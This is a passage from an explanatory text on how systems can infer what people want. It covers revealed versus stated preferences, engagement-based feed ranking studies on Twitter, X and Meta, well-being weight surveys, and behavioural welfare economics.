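| −1.00 | +2.39 (temptation) | 80% | −0.80 |

A welfare-maximising restaurant should keep the trolley in two of these cases and remove it in the other. Watching more dinners would not help it decide. The 95% range for the total pull is roughly 0 to 2.8 after ten dinners and would narrow to about 1.2 to 1.5 after a thousand with the same proportion, but the restaurant still wouldn't know how much of the pull is temptation.

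Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and biases. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, every reward function would fit that behaviour, because it could be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.

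Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards together, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. For example, the diner may want nothing and act by reflex, or may want to do exactly what they do at every moment and so never make a mistake. A program for either explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. Since any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, none can be much shorter.

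A believable account of the diner would probably be longer, because it would have to include details of human bias. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account would be longer, but they list this claim as a conjecture. They also have to exclude programming languages contrived to make the right answer the shortest.

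Their result about opposites is harder to avoid. If we reverse all the rewards in any explanation of someone's behaviour, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether a diner loves dessert and usually manages to get it, or hates dessert and usually fails to avoid it.

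### What can separate the explanations?

People often agree about what others want. If a diner keeps eating dessert, for example, nobody concludes that he hates it and keeps failing to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. A designer can build some of these into a system, but they cannot be learned from behaviour alone.

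With the right assumption, a small amount of new data can be enough to separate preference from temptation. Suppose the designer assumes that temptation works only when the trolley is in sight, and lets the diner order in the morning. If the diner then asks for a second dessert 27% of the time, the noisy-choice formula gives a difference of −1, so temptation must account for the 2.39 between that and the earlier estimate of +1.39. But this result depends heavily on the assumption. If morning orders mainly reflect a wish to look disciplined, +1.39 could still be the right answer.

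Owain Evans and colleagues took a similar approach in 2015. They specified possible biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the near future, and then estimated the biases and the preferences together. This works if the person's real bias is among those specified. A more flexible method starts with a planner close to the noisy-choice model and adjusts it to fit the data. This method assumes that people are at least roughly rational.

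We could also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is even better. These goals are opposites, but we could tell which one she has by checking whether her decision depends on the cards or on Bob's manner. If Alice were a computer program, we could check this by reading the code, but for a human we would need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

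We could instead ask Alice what she wants, but her answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if we assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. That assumption is also normative, though it is usually more plausible than assuming that her actions always reflect what she wants.

### A kind platform that sees only engagement

This problem affects what millions of people see on online platforms. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl somewhere else. Their model assumes that the platform is run only to make its users better off, not for profit.

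A user watches items one at a time. Each item takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. While she is still interested, an item gives her v̄ on average, and after each one she stays interested with probability q. An impulsive part of her, "system 1", carries her into the next item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. Her more thoughtful part, "system 2", decides whether to open the app, but can end a session only when system 1 lets go. Her expected utility S and session length T are then

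S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

as long as S is not negative. If it would be, she stays away and both are 0. The first part of each formula covers the session she wants, and the second covers the items she watches after she has stopped getting anything from them. These are the results with W = 1 and v̄ = 2:

| Feed | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
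| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last two feeds produce sessions of the same length, but one gives her 4 units of utility and the other leaves her no better off than if she had never opened the app. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it makes the original feed steadily more moreish, engagement will double and then drop to zero when she quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the feed with the most engagement gives the user a utility of 0.

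Removing everything tempting would also be a mistake, because tempting items can also be good. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raises v̄ from 2 to 3, her utility increases from 2 to 3. If v̄ keeps rising at the same rate, raising p further to about 0.84 lengthens the session to 7.4 items and lowers her utility to 0. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her utility only up to a point, and that point can't be identified from session lengths.

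The model shows that a platform with good intentions can still harm its users, but not how often real platforms do this kind of harm. It also depends on Kleinberg and colleagues' normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. Someone who thought that Nadia's impulsive enjoyment of a joke counted would assign different utilities to the same sessions. If we accept the assumption, whether Nadia opens the app is better evidence of her preferences than how long she stays, because system 1 has no part in the decision to open it.

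### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

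The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If Nadia follows angry people, an angry feed may be what she asked for. Milli and colleagues measured what the ranking added to those choices, in standard deviations of the results for the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
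| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when tweets were ranked by engagement, so a revealed-preference analyst would say that users preferred this ranking. When asked, users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred those from the chronological feed. The effects on stated preferences are small. They suggest that engagement is more misleading on some subjects than on others, but not that it is worthless as evidence. This is a problem for any system that applies the same formula to everything a person sees.

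Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see such tweets. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the tweets Twitter had picked, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make people's feeds more pleasant but also more likely to confirm what they already believe.

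This re-ranking was exploratory, and Twitter's engagement algorithm had selected about half of the tweets it drew on. People might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The audit also could not show how either ranking would change what people post or whom they follow over time.

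### Likes, reposts and replies on X

A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's feed with people's general values. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 values, such as tradition and caring. They trained a language model on human judgements to identify the values expressed in posts. They then compared people's ranking of the values with the order in which the values appeared in or rose through their feeds, using a correlation that is +1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

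Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's "For You" ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with people's own. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was about −0.20 for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans, so the finding is more secure for Democrats.

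The likely explanation lies in which behaviour the ranking learns from:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Stanford HAI's article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table does not support this for likes or reposts, and the average for replies is negative only among Democrats. But the company's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats reply to posts in order to argue with them, the ranking may treat those replies as interest and show them more posts to argue with.

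Epstein and colleagues did not test this mechanism. Their data cover 961 engagement events by 149 people, and only about 65 of those events would be replies. The study was also observational. Matching someone's values is also not the same as making them better off, since a person who cares deeply about tradition may benefit from a post that questions it. The study does clearly show that "engagement" combines actions with different meanings. A designer who wants evidence of what people value has good reason to trust a repost more than a reply, whatever weights a platform uses to keep people on the site.

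An experiment can establish more about cause and effect. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, to one of three feeds for eight weeks. People with a chronological feed, or one designed to include less extreme posts, saw less contentious content than people with an engagement-based feed, and still had a positive experience of the platform.

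### Where behaviour is the better evidence

Behavioural evidence is much more plentiful than any other kind. Epstein and colleagues recorded 31,536 views from 1,023 people in a single day without having to ask anyone about them. Milli and colleagues needed a paid survey to get answers about roughly twenty tweets per person. They note that platforms use some survey answers in ranking, but that these are so scarce that they are harder for algorithms to predict than clicks. For most of Nadia's evenings, a system will have only her viewing history.

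Some behaviour also takes time, money or effort to fake. Anyone can say that they love the distant bakery, but the walker spends twenty minutes a day getting there and back. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers partly for this reason, and partly because people in surveys may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. But a click takes almost no time, money or effort, so it is weaker evidence of a strong preference than a purchase or a long walk.

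Finally, people's behaviour can reveal things they could not report. Nadia might never think to mention the jokes she sends her sister, but her app has a record of every one. In the study of X, both Democrats and Republicans thought on average that the ranking promoted values like their own, but an analysis of the feeds showed that it did the opposite.

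## Asking people what they prefer

Nadia's app has a record of every joke she sends to her sister, but no record of how much an extra hour's sleep is worth to her. The obvious way to find out is to ask. Researchers ask in at least four ways, and each requires its own assumptions:

| Method | Example | What the answer gives | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10?" | One number for a whole life | The answer covers everything the person cares about, in the right proportions |
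| Willingness to pay | "What would you pay each month for a cut-off at 45 minutes?" | A value in pounds | The person can put a price on it, and a pound matters about equally to everyone |
| Paired trade-off | "Would you choose a little more sleep or a little more time with your sister?" | Which gain is worth more, and, after many answers, how much more | The person can imagine one part of life changing while the rest stays the same |
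| Free text | "Describe how you want your evenings to go." | Reasons, conditions and exceptions | The person knows what they want and can put it into words |

The life-satisfaction question is the cheapest to ask. Britain's statistics office began asking a version of it in 2011, in a survey that reaches 200,000 adults. But someone who answers 7 has combined their health, marriage and job into one figure, and nobody else can see how they weighed them. They may also care about things the figure leaves out. Nadia, for example, might accept a less satisfying year to nurse her sister through an illness.

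Willingness to pay works best for things people are used to buying. A parent asked what they would pay to make their child slightly healthier has no sensible answer, except perhaps everything they have.

### Weights in place of prices

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012, final version 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues proposed an index of well-being that gives each component an explicit weight. They modelled it on real GDP, which statisticians calculate by multiplying the quantity of each good by its price in a base year and adding up the results. Prices can serve as weights because shoppers keep buying a good until one more unit is worth only what it costs. A happy family has no market price, so economists have to estimate its weight in some other way.

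The weight they want is the marginal utility of each aspect of life, meaning the gain in utility from a small improvement in it. The index for one person is

I = Σ M_j w_j,

where w_j is the person's level of aspect *j*, such as sleep, and M_j is its marginal utility. The total, I, is then a candidate for w_i, the person's well-being as a whole.

Benjamin and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. They then asked 4,608 Americans to choose between pairs of options in which a few randomly chosen aspects would be slightly, somewhat or much better for the next four years. The well-being of the respondent's family carried the most weight, and life satisfaction came 11th. Social status and power over other people came near the bottom. When respondents voted on national policies instead of choosing for themselves, the weights changed, and freedom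 of choice rose from ninth to first. A system that sets policy for millions of people would have to decide which set of weights to use.

### Points on a slider

"Slightly better" can mean different things for sleep and for family life. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) replaced these words with numbers in *What Do People Want?*. Respondents first rated aspects of their lives over the past year on a slider from 0, the lowest level, to 100, the highest. They then chose between small changes from their own ratings, such as sleep going from 58 to 62 or financial security from 70 to 73. The computer picked the size of each change at random, from 1 to 8 points, and half the time the changes were losses. Respondents could tick a box to object that a choice made no sense, for example because they had no children.

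If a point of aspect *j* is worth M_j, then a gain of Δw_j points is worth about M_j Δw_j. A respondent should choose it over a gain in aspect *k* if it is worth more. Taking logarithms, with m standing for the logarithm of M, and allowing for error, the respondent chooses *j* when

m_j − m_k + ln(Δw_j/Δw_k) + error > 0.

This is closely related to the noisy-choice model. The error is usually larger for people whose answers are less consistent, so the estimates depend more on people who answer consistently.

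The survey collected over a million trade-offs from 3,358 people. The main estimates cover 126 aspects and use the 896 people who answered questions about all of them, and who made 574,282 choices, or about 640 each. The results give the value of one point of each aspect relative to the average aspect:

| Aspect or group of aspects | Value of one point (average aspect = 1) |
|---|---|
| Your children's health (parents only) | 67 |
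| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | about 2 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

For example, suppose a parent can have either one more point of children's health or eight more points of life satisfaction. The logarithms of 67 and 2 are 4.20 and 0.69, and the logarithm of 1/8 is −2.08. Since 4.20 − 0.69 − 2.08 = 1.43, which is above zero, the parent should choose the child's health. This is the same as comparing 67 × 1 with 2 × 8. If this parent's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the parent will choose life satisfaction about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, this rises to about 24%.

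The parent would be indifferent between about 33 points of life satisfaction and one point of children's health, but the survey never offered a trade-off above 8 to 1. The model has to estimate such a large ratio from how rarely people choose the other option and from chains of comparisons through aspects of intermediate value. We can therefore be much more confident that children's health comes first than that the figure of 67 is accurate.

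A different objection is that the survey may underrate life satisfaction. The method assumes that respondents imagine their child's health improving while their own life satisfaction stays the same, which parents may find impossible. If they assume that a healthier child would also make them more satisfied, they will choose the child's health partly for that satisfaction. The 2012 paper acknowledges that it is harder to hold everything else constant when one of the aspects is very broad.

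How respondents use points also matters, because they decide for themselves how much a point of sleep or a point of financial security is. When Benjamin and colleagues instead measured each aspect in standard deviations of people's ratings, the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.992.

It would be quicker to ask people to rate how important each aspect is. Their ratings correlated at 0.84 with the logarithms of the trade-off weights, so they give much the same order. But because the relationship is logarithmic, equal steps in rated importance correspond to equal multiples of value. A designer who used the ratings directly as weights would greatly understate how much more people care about the aspects they rate highest.

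### Nadia's index

Suppose an earlier cut-off would raise Nadia's rating of her sleep from 40 to 48, but lower her rating of her relationship with her sister from 70 to 68, because she would send fewer jokes. Using the weights for sleep and for love and relationships, we get:

| Aspect | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | +8 | 1.04 | +8.3 |
| Relationship with her sister | −2 | 3.60 | −7.2 |
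| Total | | | +1.1 |

The index narrowly favours the cut-off, but it uses average weights. If Nadia cares half as much about sleep as the typical respondent, the total is −3.0 and the system should leave the feed alone. Differences of this size are common. Weights varied least for general questions about happiness and life satisfaction, and even there a respondent one standard deviation above the typical one had a weight about 1.8 to 2.6 times as large. Age, sex, income and education explained little of the variation, so a system could not work out Nadia's weights from her profile. The 2012 study pooled everyone's answers to save money and advised governments not to do the same.

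Adding more aspects can make the index worse. If better sleep also raises Nadia's life satisfaction by 2 points, including life satisfaction would add about 4 to the total, but some of that 4 is a benefit of sleep that the index has already counted.

The weights are also reliable only for small changes. Eight more points of sleep may be worth a lot to Nadia when her sleep score is 40 and little when it is 90. Benjamin and colleagues show that if people prefer a balance of good things to extremes, a fall in the index always means that the person is worse off, however large the change. A rise does not always mean that the person is better off, because the old weights may overvalue something the person now has plenty of. This is a problem for a system that maximises the index, since it searches for the largest rises. It would have to make small changes and ask people again after each one.

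### Answers that cost nothing

People often say they would pay for something and then don't. Economists call this gap between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. Benjamin and colleagues argue that it should have little effect on their weights, and cite an experiment with beef steaks by Lusk and Schroeder (2004). People may overstate what they would pay for a steak when the question is hypothetical, but in that experiment the extra amount they would pay for a better steak was statistically no different when they had to pay for real. For example, a shopper might say they would pay £12 for an ordinary steak and £15 for a good one, but actually pay only £9 and £12, a difference of £3 in both cases.

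A trade-off question asks only which of two gains a person prefers, so a general tendency to overstate how much they want things should cancel out. But evidence from choices about steaks may not apply to choices about family life, and nobody can run an experiment in which parents really give up a point of their child's health.

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, favours some aspects over others, so it does not cancel out. To measure it, the researchers asked respondents whether people would play down how much they wanted each aspect in order not to look bad. Aspects that respondents thought people would play down had lower weights, and this accounted for 15% of the variation in the logarithms of the weights. Removing the effect left the ranking much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

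Even at 15%, the effects at the extremes are large. The fitted relationship predicts that the least embarrassing aspect, children's health, will have about 15 times the weight of the most embarrassing one, having a higher income than the people around you. Some of that gap may be real, because most parents care more about their children than about out-earning the neighbours. The survey cannot separate sincere answers from answers given to look good, so a designer who needs ratios between weights has to decide how much of the gap to keep.

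The 2012 paper partly defends answers that flatter the respondent. Its respondents gave status a low weight, which conflicts with much other evidence that people care about it, and Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents were reporting the preferences they would like to have. The paper calls the assumption that stated preferences are unbiased "surely wrong", but notes that the preferences people would like to have may be a better guide to welfare than the ones that drive their behaviour. Harsanyi wanted theorists to exclude envy and malice from social utility, and these respondents may have already left out some of their less admirable preferences themselves.

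### Prices that contradict choices

All these methods assume that people have preferences before anyone asks. In experiments from 1971 onwards, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the question itself can shape the preference. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
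| Risky | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Many people chose a safe bet over a risky one but set a higher minimum selling price on the risky one, which is called a preference reversal. For example, someone might choose the safe bet but ask $3.80 for it and $5 for the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the risky bet higher every time they had chosen the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so hypothetical bias does not explain it.

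The usual explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the $16, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when they need one, using whatever the question makes prominent. A welfare-maximising system that asked for prices would give these people the risky bet, and one that asked for choices would give them the safe one. Asking more people in the same way would make each system more confident without resolving the disagreement.

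The surveys of well-being may show the same effect. In 2012, when respondents compared "slightly" and "much" better lives, life satisfaction had about two-thirds of the weight of the top aspect. In 2025, when respondents compared points, its weight was about a thirtieth of the top aspect's. The two surveys also differed in their lists of aspects, their respondents and their statistical models, so question wording is only one possible cause of the drop. Both surveys put family, health and security near the top and status near the bottom. A designer can be fairly confident of that order but should be much less confident of any particular ratio between the weights.

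### Choosing between whole lives

Adding detail can make a hypothetical question easier to imagine. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. In a sample story written to illustrate the format, Mia tours the South in a folk band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The survey used 28 basic stories of this kind. The researchers varied each character's income and age at death, and sometimes added a sentence about good health or hardship at work. Income and length of life both affected people's choices, so the researchers could estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life without asking anyone to put a price on a year.

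The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. Two different people shown the same pair agreed 61% of the time. The researchers estimate from these figures that people answered as if at random in about 30% of cases. Without this noise, they estimate that about 80% of people would prefer one life in a typical pair and 20% the other. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants, even when they have spent two minutes reading.

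The researchers also gave the same stories to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, before the human results were published. Its choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choices did. The researchers estimate that it picked the life most people truly preferred in 86% of pairs when it answered at once and 92% when it reasoned first. But reasoning moved the values its choices implied for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work further from the human ones. They were within 50% of the human values when the model answered at once, and differed from them by 50% to 150% when it reasoned first.

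This could make surveys much cheaper, but it doesn't provide w_i for a particular person. Giving the model a respondent's age, sex and family situation, and even their answers to eight questions about their attitudes, did not meaningfully improve its predictions. It had learned roughly what a typical American wants, which may not be what Nadia's sister wants.

Abdel Haq and colleagues also argue that choices are not automatically better evidence than statements. Economists often infer the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If a job pays £500 a year more and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, workers who accept it seem to value a life at £5 million. But if they believe the risk is 1 in 50,000, the same choice implies a value of £25 million. Dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in other ways, and the people who take them may worry less about risk than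 most. Similarly, forgetting a seatbelt doesn't show that a driver places little value on his life. The life stories avoid these problems, but respondents don't have to live the life they choose.

### Instructions for an agent

People increasingly state their preferences to AI agents, which then act for them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent does better with a person's instructions or with a record of their choices. They asked 267 Americans to make 13 choices between lotteries, then to write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, tried to predict those from different information:

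| Information given to the agent | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

The participants had good reason to write carefully, because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. Yet an agent given just two well-chosen earlier choices did as well as one given the participant's prompt. Written prompts could convey more than this, since AI-written ones did almost as well as the full set of choices. The AI-written prompts were more than six times as long as the participants' and referred more often to "expected value", whereas people wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning it.

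Prompts worked worst for people whose choices broke the standard rules of rational choice. For example, someone may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. With each such inconsistency, the prompt's accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points and that of the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

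The earlier choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and the prompt for 28%, with the rest tied. Participants also picked which of the two agents would act for them. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the better one, which was not significantly better than chance. So a designer cannot rely on users to decide how the system should learn what they want.

The experiment is a fair test of prediction, but it favours choices as a measure of welfare because it counts the later choices as correct by definition. If a participant wrote "take more risks than I usually dare to" and the agent obeyed, that would count as an error. So would following Nadia's request for 30 minutes of videos, because she would go on to watch 90.

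### Surveys in the feed

Social media companies already use survey answers to rank what people see. In January 2026, Meta described a system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. It asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Few people see the question, so Meta trained a model to predict the answers for everyone else. The model's inputs include existing predictions of behaviour such as likes and watch time, so for most users the "stated" preference is an estimate based largely on what they do.

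The predictions are still better than Meta's older rules. Only 48.3% of the videos that those rules identified as matching users' interests did match them, according to the users themselves. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Engagement rose by 5.2% and more users came back, which Meta also counts as successes.

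Retention has become the main test of whether a survey question is worth asking. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, also at Meta, compared three questions, each with between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers from users in 18 countries. They checked whether adding the answers to a model of user behaviour helped it to predict who would return the next day:

| Question added to the model | Accuracy |
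|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues built it into the ranking on a large platform. In a 14-day trial, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, while reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. The drops in reports and "not interested" clicks are some evidence that people liked the new feed better. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that two weeks is too short to show whether it was good for them in the long run.

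Returning is itself behaviour, so judging a survey by how well it predicts retention brings back the problem the survey was meant to solve. Returning is probably better evidence than watching for longer, since in the model of Kleinberg and his co-authors a person's more thoughtful side decides whether to open the app. But people also return out of habit. Nadia comes back every night, and could truthfully answer "very likely" when asked if she will return, while wishing she spent less time on the feed. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to asking about her welfare, but it did not help predict whether she would return, so a company that chose its questions by that test would stop asking it.

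## Separating mistakes from preferences

The system now has a log of what Nadia watches and her answers about what she wants, and the two conflict. To compute w_i from them, it needs a way to decide which of her choices to trust.

If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the price list is confusing, we can safely call that a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept this but describe a harder case. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked what prices they would accept to sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

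The groups differed only in the frame, a feature of how a choice appears to someone that does not change its outcomes. Already holding a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

### Ranking only what people never reverse

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to proceed without answering that question. As Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, explains, their framework ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. In symbols,

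x P* y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y.

Here X is a set of options, d is the frame and C(X, d) is what the person chooses. G, the welfare-relevant domain, is the set of choices the analyst keeps as evidence of the person's values after discarding suspected mistakes. If a student would value the mug at $3 as a chooser and $7 as a seller, the framework ranks the mug above $2 and below $8 but does not rank it against $5.

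In 2016, Bernheim showed that this is the only ranking that meets three conditions. It must contain no cycles, it must put x above y if the person never picks y when x is available, and it must never imply that the person could have done better than a choice the analyst has kept. A ranking that put the mug above $5 would break the last condition, because the student takes the $5 in one of the two frames.

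The ranking cannot contain cycles. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. A person offered all three has to choose one, but each ranks below another available option, so under the rule they would never choose any of them. This argument depends on knowing what people choose from sets of more than two options. Cycles can still appear in data that contain only choices between pairs, and AI developers often collect preferences in this form.

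Taken literally, "never" would leave almost everything unranked, because people are inconsistent even within a single frame, as the repeated questions in the survey of life stories showed. A designer could instead estimate what a person usually chooses in each frame and apply the rule to differences between frames. Bernheim also considers following the majority across frames, but he objects that there are many ways to count frames and that a rare frame may be the one in which the person understands the options best.

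### Nadia and the reminder

Suppose Nadia's app has two settings. The limit stops the videos after 45 minutes. The reminder shows a message after 45 minutes while the videos play on. She sees the settings on two different screens:

| Screen | What it shows | Her choice | What she thinks the reminder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings page | A sentence about each setting | Limit | Shows a message while the videos play on |
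| Pop-up | The two names only | Reminder | Pauses the videos until she taps |

If the system keeps both choices, it cannot rank the settings, because she has chosen each when the other was available. It then asks her what she expects the reminder to do, and her answer after the pop-up is wrong. This mistake justifies removing the pop-up choice from the welfare-relevant domain. That leaves only her choice on the settings page, so the limit now ranks above the reminder. If she had described the reminder correctly both times, the settings would have stayed unranked, even if the designer thought the limit was sensible.

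In his 2016 paper, Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with information they have, and they would choose something else without the misunderstanding. In his example, Norma has looked inside a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She later misremembers the pears as bananas, which she likes better than apples, and picks the yellow box. Her choice is a mistake if she would pick the red box after looking again, but not if she also likes pears better than apples.

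Bernheim's definition avoids circularity because it refers only to what Norma believes about the boxes and what she would choose if she remembered correctly. Analysts who instead define mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences need to know those preferences first, and they usually infer them from the choices that are not mistakes.

Regret is weaker evidence of a mistake than a false belief is. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind. If she says she forgot about the pears, we can identify the mistake. Nadia saying "I wish I'd gone to bed earlier" also doesn't show that staying up was a mistake. But the system could ask her at the end of a session how long she has been watching. If she says 40 minutes when it was 90, she chose the later videos while mistaken about the time.

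A test of general knowledge can also justify discarding a choice. Bernheim compares an investment of $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days with a promise of $24 in 15 days. Both pay the same amount to the nearest dollar. Suppose Norman would pay at most $12 for the investment and $18 for the promise. The gap shows only that the framing affects him. If he also fails a test on compound interest, an analyst can discard the $12 valuation and conclude that he loses $5 if he turns down the investment at a price of $13.

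Without the knowledge test, analysts can easily assume a misunderstanding that nobody has shown. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when it is added at the till. They treated the purchases with tax-inclusive tags as the accurate ones, although their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. In 2008, Bernheim cited this work as a successful application of his framework. By 2016, he thought it had not met the burden of proof, because shoppers might know about a tax and still weigh it differently when they see it on the tag.

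### Three ways to choose badly

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if it differs from what a planner would choose who had the same information, fully knew the person's objectives and could always find the best option. They prefer this word to "mistake" because a shortcut can be worth taking when thinking is hard work, even if someone with more time or computing power could do better.

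In their model, a perfect decision picks the option x from the set X that maximises u(F_x). F_x gives the probabilities of the consequences of x, and u represents the person's own objectives. A decision can go wrong in three ways:

- The person misunderstands the options or their consequences, and so works with a false X or F. Nadia did this with the pop-up.
- They pursue the wrong objective, some v in place of u.
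- They understand everything and have the right objective but fail to pick the best option, perhaps because they compared only the first two on a list.

Bernheim and his co-authors doubt that anyone can show with evidence that a person has the wrong objective. They consider the claim that people have too many sugary drinks because they give their health too little weight. A critic could show that these people never think about their health, have false beliefs about the risks, or don't understand what illness would do to their lives, but these are all misunderstandings of the consequences. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the critic has no further facts to offer.

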